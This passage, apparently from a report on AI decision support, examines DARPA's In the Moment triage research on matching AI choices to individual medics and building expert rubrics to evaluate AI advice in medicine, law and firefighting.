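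Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single choices to whole sequences of actions. It looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour the best available, but many rewards always fit. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other. Ruling that out still leaves many candidates. If a medic applies tourniquets and all those patients survive, his actions fit a reward of 10 per survivor, but they fit a reward of 4 per tourniquet plus 6 per survivor equally well. An AI trained on the second reward might put tourniquets on people who do not need them. The designers would have to observe how medics treat patients whose survival does not depend on a tourniquet, or else assume which reward is right.

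It helps to check the inferred priorities against a second source. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), 24 students used a slider to weigh saving health against saving time before each of three simulated missions, then accepted or rejected an AI's recommendations. If a person's slider setting conflicts with their choices, one of the two is misleading, and the designers can ask the person about particular cases.

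### Why DARPA wanted to match individuals

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced its In the Moment program in March 2022. DARPA wanted algorithms that could take over decisions such as battlefield triage without human supervision, in situations where trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer. Developers usually test an AI against answers that people agree on. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposes a method borrowed from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the edge of an organ. An algorithm does well if the edge it draws falls within the range of edges the radiologists draw.

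DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), gives several reasons for matching particular people. Developers of self-driving cars can fix the value of each risk in advance because the rules of the road rarely change, but a military commander's intentions may change during an operation. The senior surgeon in a combat support hospital would also probably have to answer for every medical decision made there, including those made by an algorithm, so DARPA expects that he would use one only if it decided much as he does.

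In the call's other example, soldiers with little medical training would get triage decisions modelled on a group of experienced medics. That system should not copy its users. The programme's first phase accordingly aimed to match a group, or at least its largest cluster, and the second aimed to match one person.

Responsibility seems the best of these reasons. A surgeon who must answer for a decision has some claim to set the priorities behind it, within the law and the service's policy. The argument from disagreement is weaker because experts who disagree are sometimes just wrong, as some responders were in Park and colleagues' triage exercise.

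DARPA defined trust as willingness to delegate and set its targets accordingly. Triage professionals were to prefer the matched algorithm to an unmatched one 60 per cent of the time in the first phase and 85 per cent in the second (80 in another passage of the same document). The correlation between the score for how closely an algorithm matched a person and that person's trust in it was to be 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. A third target concerned how precisely developers could tune an algorithm to a group or a person, and none of the targets required better outcomes for patients.

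### Sixty-two written dilemmas

The programme describes people by decision attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how a person makes hard choices. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) chose six attributes from earlier research and from cognitive task analysis interviews with triage experts. Protocol focus means keeping to the rules even when an exception looks sensible. Fairness means not favouring people for their group, status or past actions. Risk aversion is a preference for outcomes that vary less, and continuing care is a tendency to stay with the current patient. Moral desert means favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries, and utilitarianism means trying to save the most people.

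Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 triage scenarios with fixed answers, each labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute. Of these scenarios, 21 covered utilitarianism, 12 continuing care, 12 moral desert, 8 risk aversion, 6 fairness and 3 protocol focus. The researchers gave a language model a description of a decision-maker, such as a very fair or very unfair one, and counted how often the model picked the answer with the matching label.

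They also tried combining repeated answers. To make a model act with high fairness, they collected five answers under the "fair" description and five under the "unfair" one, then counted each "fair" answer as a vote for the option it chose and each "unfair" answer as a vote against. With this method Llama 2 13B, the best of four small models from 2023, picked the intended answer 83 per cent of the time for high levels of an attribute such as fairness and 86 per cent for low levels, up from about 50 per cent without any description. Falcon 7B stayed below 50 per cent. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are much more capable.

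The more lasting problem is that the scoring didn't use any medic's choices. Each scenario's author chose the labels, which a colleague reviewed, and Hu and colleagues wanted them to be obvious. The interviews helped determine which attributes to study, but a high score shows that a model can act out a description and is little evidence that the description fits any expert. Later work has kept the same attributes. *DecisionFlow* (2025) treats the high and low ends of all six as twelve separate targets, so a model can earn points for making unfair choices when told to.

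Kitware, a company that built algorithms for the programme, later made the matching finer-grained. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple formula picks the option nearest to the target. If a medic's level for saving the most lives is 0.7 and the options rate 0.9 and 0.6, the system picks the second. This lets the system reproduce a moderate tendency, which an instruction to be "high" or "low" cannot do. But a level of 0.7 doesn't show how many expected survivors the medic would give up to treat the worst injured first. The logistic model gives that trade-off, which an objective must include.

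### Comparing a medic's profile with an AI's

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how one of the programme's teams measured people's decision attributes. Participants chose from fixed options in short scenarios. In one, they saw two casualties and chose among five courses of action. Each answer had a score on an attribute such as volume of life (a preference for saving as many people as possible) or quality of life (a preference for casualties likely to recover good function).

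The researchers turned each person's scores into a smooth curve by placing a small bump over every score and adding the bumps together. They preferred a curve to an average because an average hides how much a person's scores vary. An early internal test supported this choice, because match scores against a single-number target mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions the team had designed to match perfectly.

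To compare a person's curve P with an AI's curve Q, they used a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It first averages the two into M, then measures how far each lies from that average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The number is 0 when two profiles are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. As a simplified example with only two kinds of answer, suppose a medic chooses the plan with the most survivors in 80 per cent of cases and treats the worst injured first in the rest. Three AIs advise on the same cases. The first also has an 80/20 split but picks at random which cases to treat as exceptions.

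| AI's choices | Divergence from the medic | Cases where it agrees with him |
|---|---|---|
| Most survivors in a random 80% of cases | 0 | 68% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.07 | 50% |
| Always most survivors | 0.11 | 80% |

The first AI has a perfect divergence score and the coin comes second, but the AI with the worst divergence has the highest agreement of the three on actual cases. Pooling a person's answers into one curve removes the information about which case prompted which answer, and a medic probably had reasons for making his exceptions where he did. Designers of an adviser should therefore report agreement on new cases alongside any comparison of profiles.

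Cohn and colleagues assume that attributes are stable traits. In their example, a medic favours survivable casualties at first, then turns to the most critical ones once enough people are safe. They count this as the same underlying preference in a new context. That is plausible, and a choice model could represent it with a weight per survivor that falls as the number saved rises. But the researchers need to specify the pattern in advance. Otherwise, they could attribute any change in behaviour to context, and no answers could show that the trait is unstable.

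### Three attempts to link a match with trust

The team's first study had only ten participants, some of them laypeople, who answered 28 questions across three scenarios. Their answers formed clusters on three attributes, which Cohn and colleagues take as a sign of distinct decision styles. But clustering methods will divide almost any data into groups, so clusters from ten people are weak evidence of distinct styles.

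The second study tested the programme's main idea. Its 32 participants were military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. Each answered questions about two attributes, volume and quality of life, both as text and in virtual reality, then saw the decisions of anonymous decision-makers and rated how far they trusted them. Some of these decision-makers were AIs, of two kinds. One was a language model. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, by Molineaux, Weber and colleagues, describes the other, which found similar past cases and adapted the decisions made in them. How well the AI matched the participant did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

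Cohn and colleagues blamed the measurements more than the idea. They had asked roughly 12 questions per attribute, although their early analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. Under the choice model, if a medic picks the plan with more survivors in about 65 per cent of 12 equivalent questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his true rate runs from about 36 to 86 per cent. With 40 questions, it would run from about 49 to 78 per cent. A profile built from 12 answers could easily put a medic on the wrong side of the midpoint, and an AI matched to that profile would then match him poorly. With only 32 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

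For the third study, the team made the trade-offs clearer. Each case now included an estimate of injury severity based on the casualty's visible vital signs, and participants saw the options the AI had rejected as well as the one it chose. However, the team also cut each scenario to six questions, even though there had already been too few. This time, a closer match predicted more trust and more willingness to delegate for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent.

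The researchers then changed how they scored the attributes. Until then, experts had decided what each answer indicated about a person. Under the new method, a larger group of people first answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic scenarios. From their answers, the team worked out how likely someone with a given level of the attribute was to give each response, and used those probabilities to estimate each participant's level from a few choices. When the team rescored the third study this way, the results were positive for both attributes.

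The new scoring method is probably better than the old one because it uses people's behaviour to infer what an answer means. Its result is still weak evidence about quality of life, because the team looked for a new score after the old one had failed for that attribute, and then tried it on the same answers. If the first rescoring had also failed, they could have tried another. A convincing test would fix the scoring method first and then apply it to new medics.

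### Results with military medics

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a later study that recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. The study used four attributes. Merit focus is the tendency to put patients first or last according to their moral responsibility for what happened. Affiliation focus is the tendency to favour patients connected with one's own military unit. The other two are how far medics put their own safety first, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

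The researchers measured participants' attributes, then showed each participant decisions from an AI set to match them, an AI set to be as unlike them as possible, and a baseline AI with no information about attributes. Participants trusted an AI more when it matched them more closely. The correlation between match and trust was 0.22 for single attributes (p = 0.002) and 0.23 for several at once (p < 0.001), so both are unlikely to be due to chance. The effects are small, as a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Both correlations are also below even the programme's first target of 0.3, although DARPA had specified a slightly different statistic.

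When participants had to choose, they picked the matched AI over the baseline 85 per cent of the time, which meets the programme's final target. The two results are compatible because people use rating scales differently and their ratings are noisy, but a direct choice can reveal a mild preference that most of them share.

The reason for the 85 per cent preference is less clear. The baseline AI had no information about what medics value, so participants may have preferred the matched AI because it decided like a medic, whether or not it matched them individually. McVay and colleagues also report that the matched and baseline AIs differed from each other more than the participants did. Testing a third AI, matched to the average medic, would show how much of the preference depends on matching the individual. If medics liked this AI nearly as much as the individually matched one, a service could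 avoid building a profile of every user.

McVay and colleagues also tested whether answers to the written questions predict behaviour in a less scripted setting. Participants moved freely through a mass-casualty scene in virtual reality, and their attribute scores predicted the order in which they treated people, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties and how they reacted to a threat. This check is important because a medic might choose one option on a screen and do something else when surrounded by casualties. The presentation does not give effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much to rely on these results.

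*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) is the programme's fullest publication and covers two studies. In the first, a closer match between decision-makers predicted trust across six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. The second used more realistic medicine and two kinds of AI, and a closer match again predicted trust and willingness to use the AI. Together with the military study, these results make the basic finding fairly secure, despite the null result with 32 participants.

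British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes tests of merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life. The trial could provide the missing test of quality of life on new people, but Dstl's March 2026 announcement gave no results.

In the British trial, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. Cohn and colleagues also hid this from their participants. Hiding it keeps general attitudes to computers from affecting the ratings. But a medic in the field will know that he is handing a casualty to software, which may change how willing he is to do it.

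DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for companies seeking a related contract, still presents the link between matching and trust as a hypothesis and says, "We need to understand what to align to."

### Trust without competence

People may trust an AI that makes the same decisions they do because they believe their own decisions are right, even if those decisions are wrong. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. Participants worked through simulated triage cases and saw AI decisions that agreed or disagreed with their own. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87 per cent (odds ratio 1.87, p = 0.02). Because the participants had no expertise for the AI to match, their trust can't have been a response to good triage.

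Explanations did not correct for this. Participants who got no explanation seemed to trust the AI less, though the difference could be chance (odds ratio 0.64, p = 0.10). Explanations had the most effect on people the AI already agreed with. This combination is worrying in an adviser, because a mistaken medic would get advice that repeats his mistake, along with a fluent explanation supporting it.

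A medic's trust is better evidence than a layperson's, since he knows more about injuries. But the In the Moment studies did not test whether the decisions that medics trusted would have saved more patients, and for many of the trade-offs no such test exists. Designers should use one where it does. For example, whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found depends partly on how many others are likely to be out of sight and how fast they are deteriorating. A medic who prefers to stay is therefore partly predicting that staying will save more lives, and he could be wrong. A simulation can estimate which policy would save more lives under various assumptions.

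*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a better basis for delegating. It argues that a person should consider how closely the AI's values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions are available to it. An AI that shares a surgeon's priorities does not help if it misjudges who is bleeding to death. An AI with slightly different priorities but much better estimates of patients' chances of survival might do more of what the surgeon wants than a perfect copy of the surgeon would. The paper adds that trusting an AI with every kind of problem requires a near-perfect match in values and complete confidence in its beliefs, which is rare.

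### Describing medics and choosing aims

A medic's priorities may be unfit for an AI to pursue even when they are described accurately. The clearest example is affiliation focus, where medics favour members of their own unit. Medics may well do this, and researchers need to measure how much in order to predict their behaviour, but an AI that showed the same favouritism could break the law. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949), allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded and sick soldiers are treated. It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality and similar grounds. A casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross likewise explains that priority can be based on medical reasons but not on nationality.

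Dstl's version of the question makes the injuries comparable, so favouring a comrade only breaks a tie. Even then, his unit is not a medical reason for treating him first, and the AI could take the nearest casualty or choose at random. Merit focus also relies on a non-medical reason. Dstl illustrates it by asking whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. If the attacker is a wounded soldier who is bleeding faster, Article 12 requires the medic to treat him first, though many people would sympathise with a medic who chose the victim.

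A similar objection applies to civilian ambulance services, although the Convention does not govern them. Crews may feel less sympathy for a drunk driver than for the family he hit, but a public service would find it hard to defend software that prioritized patients accordingly.

The programme's attributes therefore need sorting before anyone builds them into an objective. The last column below is one proposal.

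| Attribute | What a high scorer tends to do | Use in an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of life | Saves as many people as possible | An aim, with a weight approved by the responsible authority |
| Quality of life | Favours casualties likely to recover good function | Doubtful, because it can put disabled people last |
| Risk aversion | Accepts a worse average for a narrower range of outcomes | Adjustable by the commander within limits |
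| Continuing care; staying over searching | Keeps treating the present patients | A tactic to test against survival |
| Personal safety | Protects himself under threat | A limit on the danger the AI may ask him to accept |
| Merit focus | Favours the blameless | Measure it, but give it no weight |
| Affiliation focus | Favours his own unit | Measure it, but give it no weight |

Cohn and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that a system matched to someone who strongly prioritises quality of life could neglect patients with severe disabilities, and conclude that personal matching should stay within official standards. In practice, the AI would first discard every option that the law or the triage protocol rules out, then use the medic's priorities to choose among the rest.

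It would be a mistake to stop measuring the unacceptable attributes. Suppose a medic favours comrades, and comrades are usually the nearest casualties. If the designers leave unit membership out of the choice model, the model will explain his choices by distance and give nearness too large a weight. The AI would then go on favouring his comrades without any reference to their unit. The designers should instead include the feature when they estimate the weights:

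U = a × (expected survivors) + b × (treats the worst injured) + c × (treats own unit)

They can then set c, the weight on a patient being from the medic's own unit, to zero in the AI. If the medic's weights are a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, he will give up as much as half an expected survivor to treat a comrade first, a trade the AI will not make. This works only if the questions include distant comrades and nearby strangers, because otherwise the medic's answers don't show whether he favors patients for being comrades or for being close by.

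An AI corrected in this way matches the medic less closely, so the programme's evidence suggests he may trust it slightly less. A service that judged its advisers by trust alone would count the correction as a fault. Patients, by contrast, may assume that software is unbiased, and few would think to check whether an AI had copied a medic's partiality. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, people writing about who should allocate scarce care described automated systems as free of bias more often than they described human decision-makers that way.

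For the remaining weights, medics' choices are evidence of what experienced people consider reasonable, and the designers can collect similar evidence from the public. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports an experiment in which 3,000 American adults repeatedly chose between two descriptions of a medical visit involving AI. The descriptions varied in six features, and the AI's accuracy influenced the choices most. A health authority could similarly ask residents to choose between the two triage plans. If medics would give up 0.5 expected survivors to treat the worst injured first and residents would give up only 0.1, the authority would have to choose a figure and justify it.

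## Turning expert judgment into evaluation criteria

Choice experiments show which prewritten options experts prefer. An AI adviser at a fire writes its own advice, so its testers need criteria for judging that advice, and some assurance that two competent people would apply the criteria in the same way.

### From interview to working rubric

In October 2026, Goldfarb and colleagues published a method adapted from cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods that includes the critical decision method. Experts judge actual AI outputs instead of recalling an incident. They explain their verdicts, while the interviewer asks which details mattered, what the expert compared the output with, and what would have changed the verdict.

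For the fire adviser, the designers could give ten officers a record of the basement fire up to the moment the lieutenant stepped back, along with a dozen pieces of advice from different models. An officer who couldn't list the qualities of good advice may still see at once that one of the answers would get somebody killed. The officer's reasons for rejecting it become the first draft of a criterion.

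A small group then compares the transcripts and drafts criteria, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. Goldfarb and colleagues found that experts from different professions evaluated answers in a similar order: they decided what kind of answer the question called for, checked its premises, looked for the marks of quality in their field, and then judged the answer as a whole. The group tries the draft criteria on examples and rewrites them until outside experts can apply them consistently.

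Next, experts who are new to the criteria should label a large number of answers without seeing each other's labels. The people who wrote "recognises danger to the crew" may agree on what it means only because they spent a week discussing it.

The designers then sort the disagreements with help from the raters' written reasons. Suppose two officers disagree over whether an answer withdraws the crew "in good time". If one counts from the crew's arrival and the other from the first failed attack with the hose, the designers can fix the wording. If both count from the first failed attack, but one would have left then and the other would have tried the hose again, they differ about how much risk to take, and rewording won't settle that. Goldfarb and colleagues settle such cases by escalation and, if necessary, a vote, but they concede that a single label hides ambiguity that may matter. A fire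 service should keep both answers on file and let whoever is responsible for its risk policy choose between them.

Finally, engineers fit an automated judge to the experts' labels. They run it, find the criteria on which its labels differ most from the experts', change its instructions and repeat. Goldfarb and colleagues freeze the criteria before this stage so that the engineers cannot improve the results by changing what the labels mean. Ordinary program code handles tasks that need no judgment, such as adding up points. For the last test, the engineers use answers that they did not use for fitting.

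### Measuring agreement

Goldfarb and colleagues measure agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if the same labels had fallen on the answers at random. Suppose two officers judge whether ten answers meet a criterion. Both say yes to five and no to three, and they split on two. They disagree on 2 of 10 answers, so Do = 0.2. Between them they gave 20 labels, 12 yes and 8 no. The chance that two labels drawn at random from the 20 differ is

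De = 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.505

α = 1 − 0.2 / 0.505 ≈ 0.60

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Goldfarb and colleagues require at least 0.67, so this criterion would need rewording even though the officers agreed 80 per cent of the time.

Alpha can be much lower with the same percentage of agreement. If both officers had said no to eight answers and split on the other two, they would still agree on 80 per cent, but only 2 of their 20 labels would be yes. De would fall to 0.19 and alpha to about −0.06. The officers would have agreed only on the easy cases, and never that an answer met the criterion. Dangerous advice is likely to be similarly rare, so the designers should add extra examples of it before measuring agreement, as Goldfarb and colleagues do with their rare categories.

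### What the test on news reporting found

Goldfarb and colleagues tried their method on AI answers about the news. One set of standards was for sorting each cited source into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flagging outlets under state control. Another was for judging whether the answer was politically neutral. They scored the automated judge by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge applies a label wrongly or misses one.

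| Standard | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against the experts' agreed labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Political lean fell just short of the 0.67 threshold, so by their own rule that standard needs more work. The figure for state control is also less certain than it looks, because the test included few state-controlled outlets and the confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.83.

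They also gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a short description of the task and some examples, and asked them to devise their own ways of rating sources. The expert-guided judge identified the sources that experts considered bad with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. Cohen's kappa is another measure that corrects for chance.

The expert material clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much the written standards and the labels each contributed, because the expert-guided judge had both and the agents had neither. An agent given only the labels might have closed much of the gap without any interviews. Some of the gap may also come from conventions, since the experts counted every commercial or informal source as bad and the agents had no way of knowing that.

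When the scores for single sources were averaged over a whole answer, even the expert-guided judge's ratings correlated only 0.37 with the experts'. This is a concern for fireground rubrics because a commander acts on the advice as a whole.

All five researchers are from Forum AI, which sells this kind of evaluation, so they have a commercial interest in showing that expert guidance makes a difference. News reporting is also easier to judge than firefighting, because a rater can look up facts such as who owns a newspaper but not whether a crew should have stayed another minute.

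### A rubric for the basement fire

A small rubric for the basement fire might have four criteria. The weights and the three pieces of advice in the table are invented. The first piece of advice reads, "The room is very hot but strangely quiet. Keep the hose on the kitchen, and leave by the front door if it gets worse." The second is the lieutenant's own order for everyone to get out. In the third, the adviser notices the mismatch, asks someone to check for a fire below and names an exit, but keeps the crew spraying in the meantime.

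| Criterion | Points | First advice | Lieutenant's order | Third advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the mismatch between heat and quiet | +5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Asks for a check below the floor | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| States a way out | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Keeps the crew inside | −8 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total, out of 10 | | −1 | 0 | 2 |

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the points earned by the sum of the positive weights. That sum is the maximum, 10, so the first advice scores −1/10, or −0.1.

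The table also shows a serious fault in the rubric. The order that saved the crew scores 0, while advice that might have killed them scores 2, because the rubric gives points for explaining the danger but none for escaping it. It therefore penalises experts like the lieutenant. Adding 10 points for telling the crew to leave at once would give the lieutenant 10 out of 20 and the third piece of advice 2 out of 20.

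Even then, good explanations could partly make up for a deadly instruction. *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about women's health, uses unequal penalties to limit this, deducting 5 points for failing its main safety criterion and only 1 for bad formatting. A stricter solution is an override, which gives a score of zero to any answer that keeps the crew inside, whatever else it contains. An override suits a rule with no reasonable exceptions. This one would be wrong in a rubric for fires in general, since crews have to go into burning buildings to rescue people.

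In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) also told their experts that each criterion should test one thing, but this rule can backfire. If the designers split the first criterion into "mentions the heat" and "mentions the quiet", an answer could earn both points by listing the heat and the quiet as separate observations. The lieutenant's clue was that the two did not belong together, so the criterion has to test whether the answer recognizes that mismatch.

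### Criteria that change during grading

The designers would probably not notice that their criteria gave no points for leaving until they scored an answer like the lieutenant's. This common problem is called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but they discover those criteria by grading. After reading fifty answers, an officer may mark the next one down for a fault he let pass in the third.

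*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by having people write criteria from the task alone, before they saw any answers. This kept them from tailoring criteria to a particular answer, but also from learning from the answers. Tkachenko and colleagues instead use answers to find new criteria. Their software has one model write an answer that satisfies every current criterion and a second model look for what is still missing, then turns the omissions into new criteria.

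For the fire adviser, the designers could let the criteria change while officers grade a practice set. They could then freeze the criteria, have the officers regrade the whole set, and measure agreement on new answers. If they skip the regrading, the early and later labels will follow different standards, and the automated judge will learn a mixture of the two. The designers will also have to reopen the criteria from time to time, because a newer model may make mistakes that no earlier model made. When they do, they should rescore the old answers, or a change in the rubric could be mistaken for a change in the adviser.

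### Expert rubrics in medicine and law

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is the largest set of expert rubrics in health care. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, typically 11 per conversation.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of these physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. In most cases, two physicians had graded the same answer. They disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases overall and in 25.8 per cent of those about emergency referral. Since physicians said "met" 77 per cent of the time, much of their agreement could be due to chance. A rough calculation from these figures gives an alpha a little under 0.4, far below the threshold that Goldfarb and colleagues set.

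Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders would barely help. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4 per cent where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty. So before the designers conclude that officers hold different views about risk, they should check whether the scenario left out something the officers needed to know, such as whether anyone was still in the building.

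Supplying the missing facts would not remove most of the disagreement, because their absence explained only about 3 per cent of its variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this because no physician graded the same answer twice. A fire service could easily measure it by mixing a few answers each officer has already graded, unmarked, in with the new ones.

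A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases with physicians' rubrics and a score that adjusts for answer length. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, used a language model and manual checks to compare the benchmark's criteria with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of 985 clinical criteria (89 per cent) and contradicted 28. Those 28 deserve a closer look because a physician who contradicts a guideline may know something the guideline omits, or may be mistaken, like the fire commander who thought burns over 30 per cent of the body were always fatal.

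Rubrics favour long answers, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion, and the adjustment for length addresses this weakness. In *Cura 1T* (2026), the starting model lost points on HealthBench mostly through omissions and seldom through penalties. Tkachenko and colleagues found that physicians' answers did not score highly on HealthBench's rubrics. In *WHBench*, practising clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote between 200 and 500. A commander with less than a minute cannot use 500 words, so a fireground rubric should set a word limit or require the first sentence to contain the order.

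*PRBench* covers law and finance. Its 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria and weighted each from −10 to +10. They first chose one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level, which made the weights less erratic. Independent experts accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria as valid, but this figure is not corrected for chance, and reviewers have little reason to object to a sensible criterion. The criteria were harder to apply than to accept. Over 101 tasks, two experts' verdicts on whether answers met the criteria had a kappa of 0.589, and the best automated judges agreed with the experts about equally well, at 0.60.

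#### Can a judge be more reliable than the experts?

In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 151 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a person who might be at risk from suicide, self-harm, drugs or domestic violence. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 89.4 per cent of the time, and an automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2 per cent of the time. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians were with one another.

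The comparison is uneven because either clinician may be wrong when two disagree, whereas a consensus of three or more removes many individual errors. If every item had a yes-or-no answer and clinicians made mistakes independently, a clinician who was right with probability p would agree with a colleague with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.894 gives p ≈ 0.944. On those assumptions, a typical clinician would match the correct answer about 94 per cent of the time, the same as the judge. The data are therefore compatible with a judge that is only as good as one clinician.

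The clinicians agreed least on how severe a risk of suicide was, giving the same rating in only 65.7 per cent of comparisons. They agreed 98.2 per cent of the time on the broad question of whether the chatbot had shown sound clinical judgment. An average over all the items would have hidden the disagreement about severity, and in an emergency the severity rating may determine who gets help first.

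### Letting a model write the criteria

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often ask a language model to write the rubric. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen so that the worse answer often looked better because it was longer, tidier or more confident. Automated judges picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with their own. The models were good at checking stated requirements but poor at working out unstated ones, such as the need for rest stops on a walking tour for elderly people.

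Tkachenko and colleagues at the data company Handshake AI tried to narrow the gap by repeatedly testing and revising model-written rubrics. They scored eight answers to each task with both kinds of rubric and compared the rankings. The rankings from their best rubrics had an average correlation of 0.43 with those from the experts' rubrics across four benchmarks, and 0.39 on HealthBench. A perfect correlation is unrealistic, because two experts writing separately would not produce identical rubrics either. GPT-5.1 wrote these rubrics, and newer models may do better.

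Their method of choosing a first draft works best at finding what the stronger of two models already does well, so it can miss tacit knowledge. It gives a draft credit for criteria that the stronger model's answers meet more often than the weaker model's. If neither model mentions that a hot fire is too quiet, a criterion about the quiet doesn't separate them, and a draft gets no credit for including it.

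Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result. *Xpertbench* had a model draft each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer, then had an expert rewrite and weight the criteria and a second expert review them. Using a model for the first draft saves time, but someone who starts from a fluent draft may correct it without noticing what it omits. The officers should therefore give their verdicts and reasons before they see any draft.

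### Standards for chemical spills and first aid

Two recent tests deal directly with emergencies, and neither took its standard from interviews with responders. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested models on incidents with hazardous chemicals. The correct answers for advice on how to respond came from the 2024 Emergency Response Guidebook, a 400-page manual that American crews carry. A separate exam used 865 questions from public online quizzes. The best of six models, GPT-4o, scored 52.7 per cent on the advice and 63.9 per cent on the exam, but that model is now long out of date.

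The official manual is a sensible source for incidents this rare. The scoring is less satisfactory. GPT-4-Turbo graded each answer as wrong, partly correct or perfect, which treats all partial answers alike. For distances and times, Surana and colleagues calculated the error relative to the correct value:

error = |correct − advised| / correct

The "cautiousness" measure ignores whether a distance is too long or too short. If the manual's evacuation distance is 330 feet and a model's answer is 990, the error is 2. If the model's answer is no evacuation, the error is only 1. An experienced officer would have spotted this problem at once, because moving people too far is a nuisance, but leaving them in a toxic cloud can kill them. Even when a manual gives the right answers, designers need experts to judge how bad each wrong answer is.

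In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) built a small first-aid model that runs on a phone without a signal. They wrote 41 questions and reference answers with the help of the language model Claude Fable 5, following the guidelines of the Australian and New Zealand Committee on Resuscitation. One medical professional reviewed the set twice and found 12 minor issues the first time. After revision, the reviewer rated it 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and safety, which implies that the answer key was good but not perfect.

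Four language models from different companies then graded each answer from 0 to 5. Any of twelve dangerous instructions, such as pulling out an embedded object, capped the score at 1. To check the judges, Salvi and colleagues mixed in 45 control answers whose correct score range they knew, including six with a deliberate dangerous instruction. All four judges scored every control within its range and caught all six dangerous instructions. Any fire service could copy this check with little effort.

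Real answers were harder to grade than the controls. For the basic version of the trained model, at least one judge found a dangerous instruction in 9 of the 41 answers, but all four judges agreed on only 4 of them. The planted errors covered only five of the twelve kinds of danger. The medical professional who had approved the standard later graded 40 answers and gave average scores close to the judges'. This is reassuring, but the same person both approved the standard and checked how the judges applied it.

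One of the twelve dangers is using abdominal thrusts for choking. The Australian and New Zealand guidelines recommend chest thrusts instead, but British and American first-aiders learn abdominal thrusts, so an answer that is correct in London would score 0 or 1. The designers of an emergency rubric need to record which service's rules it follows and have people from that service check it.

### Scoring when experts differ

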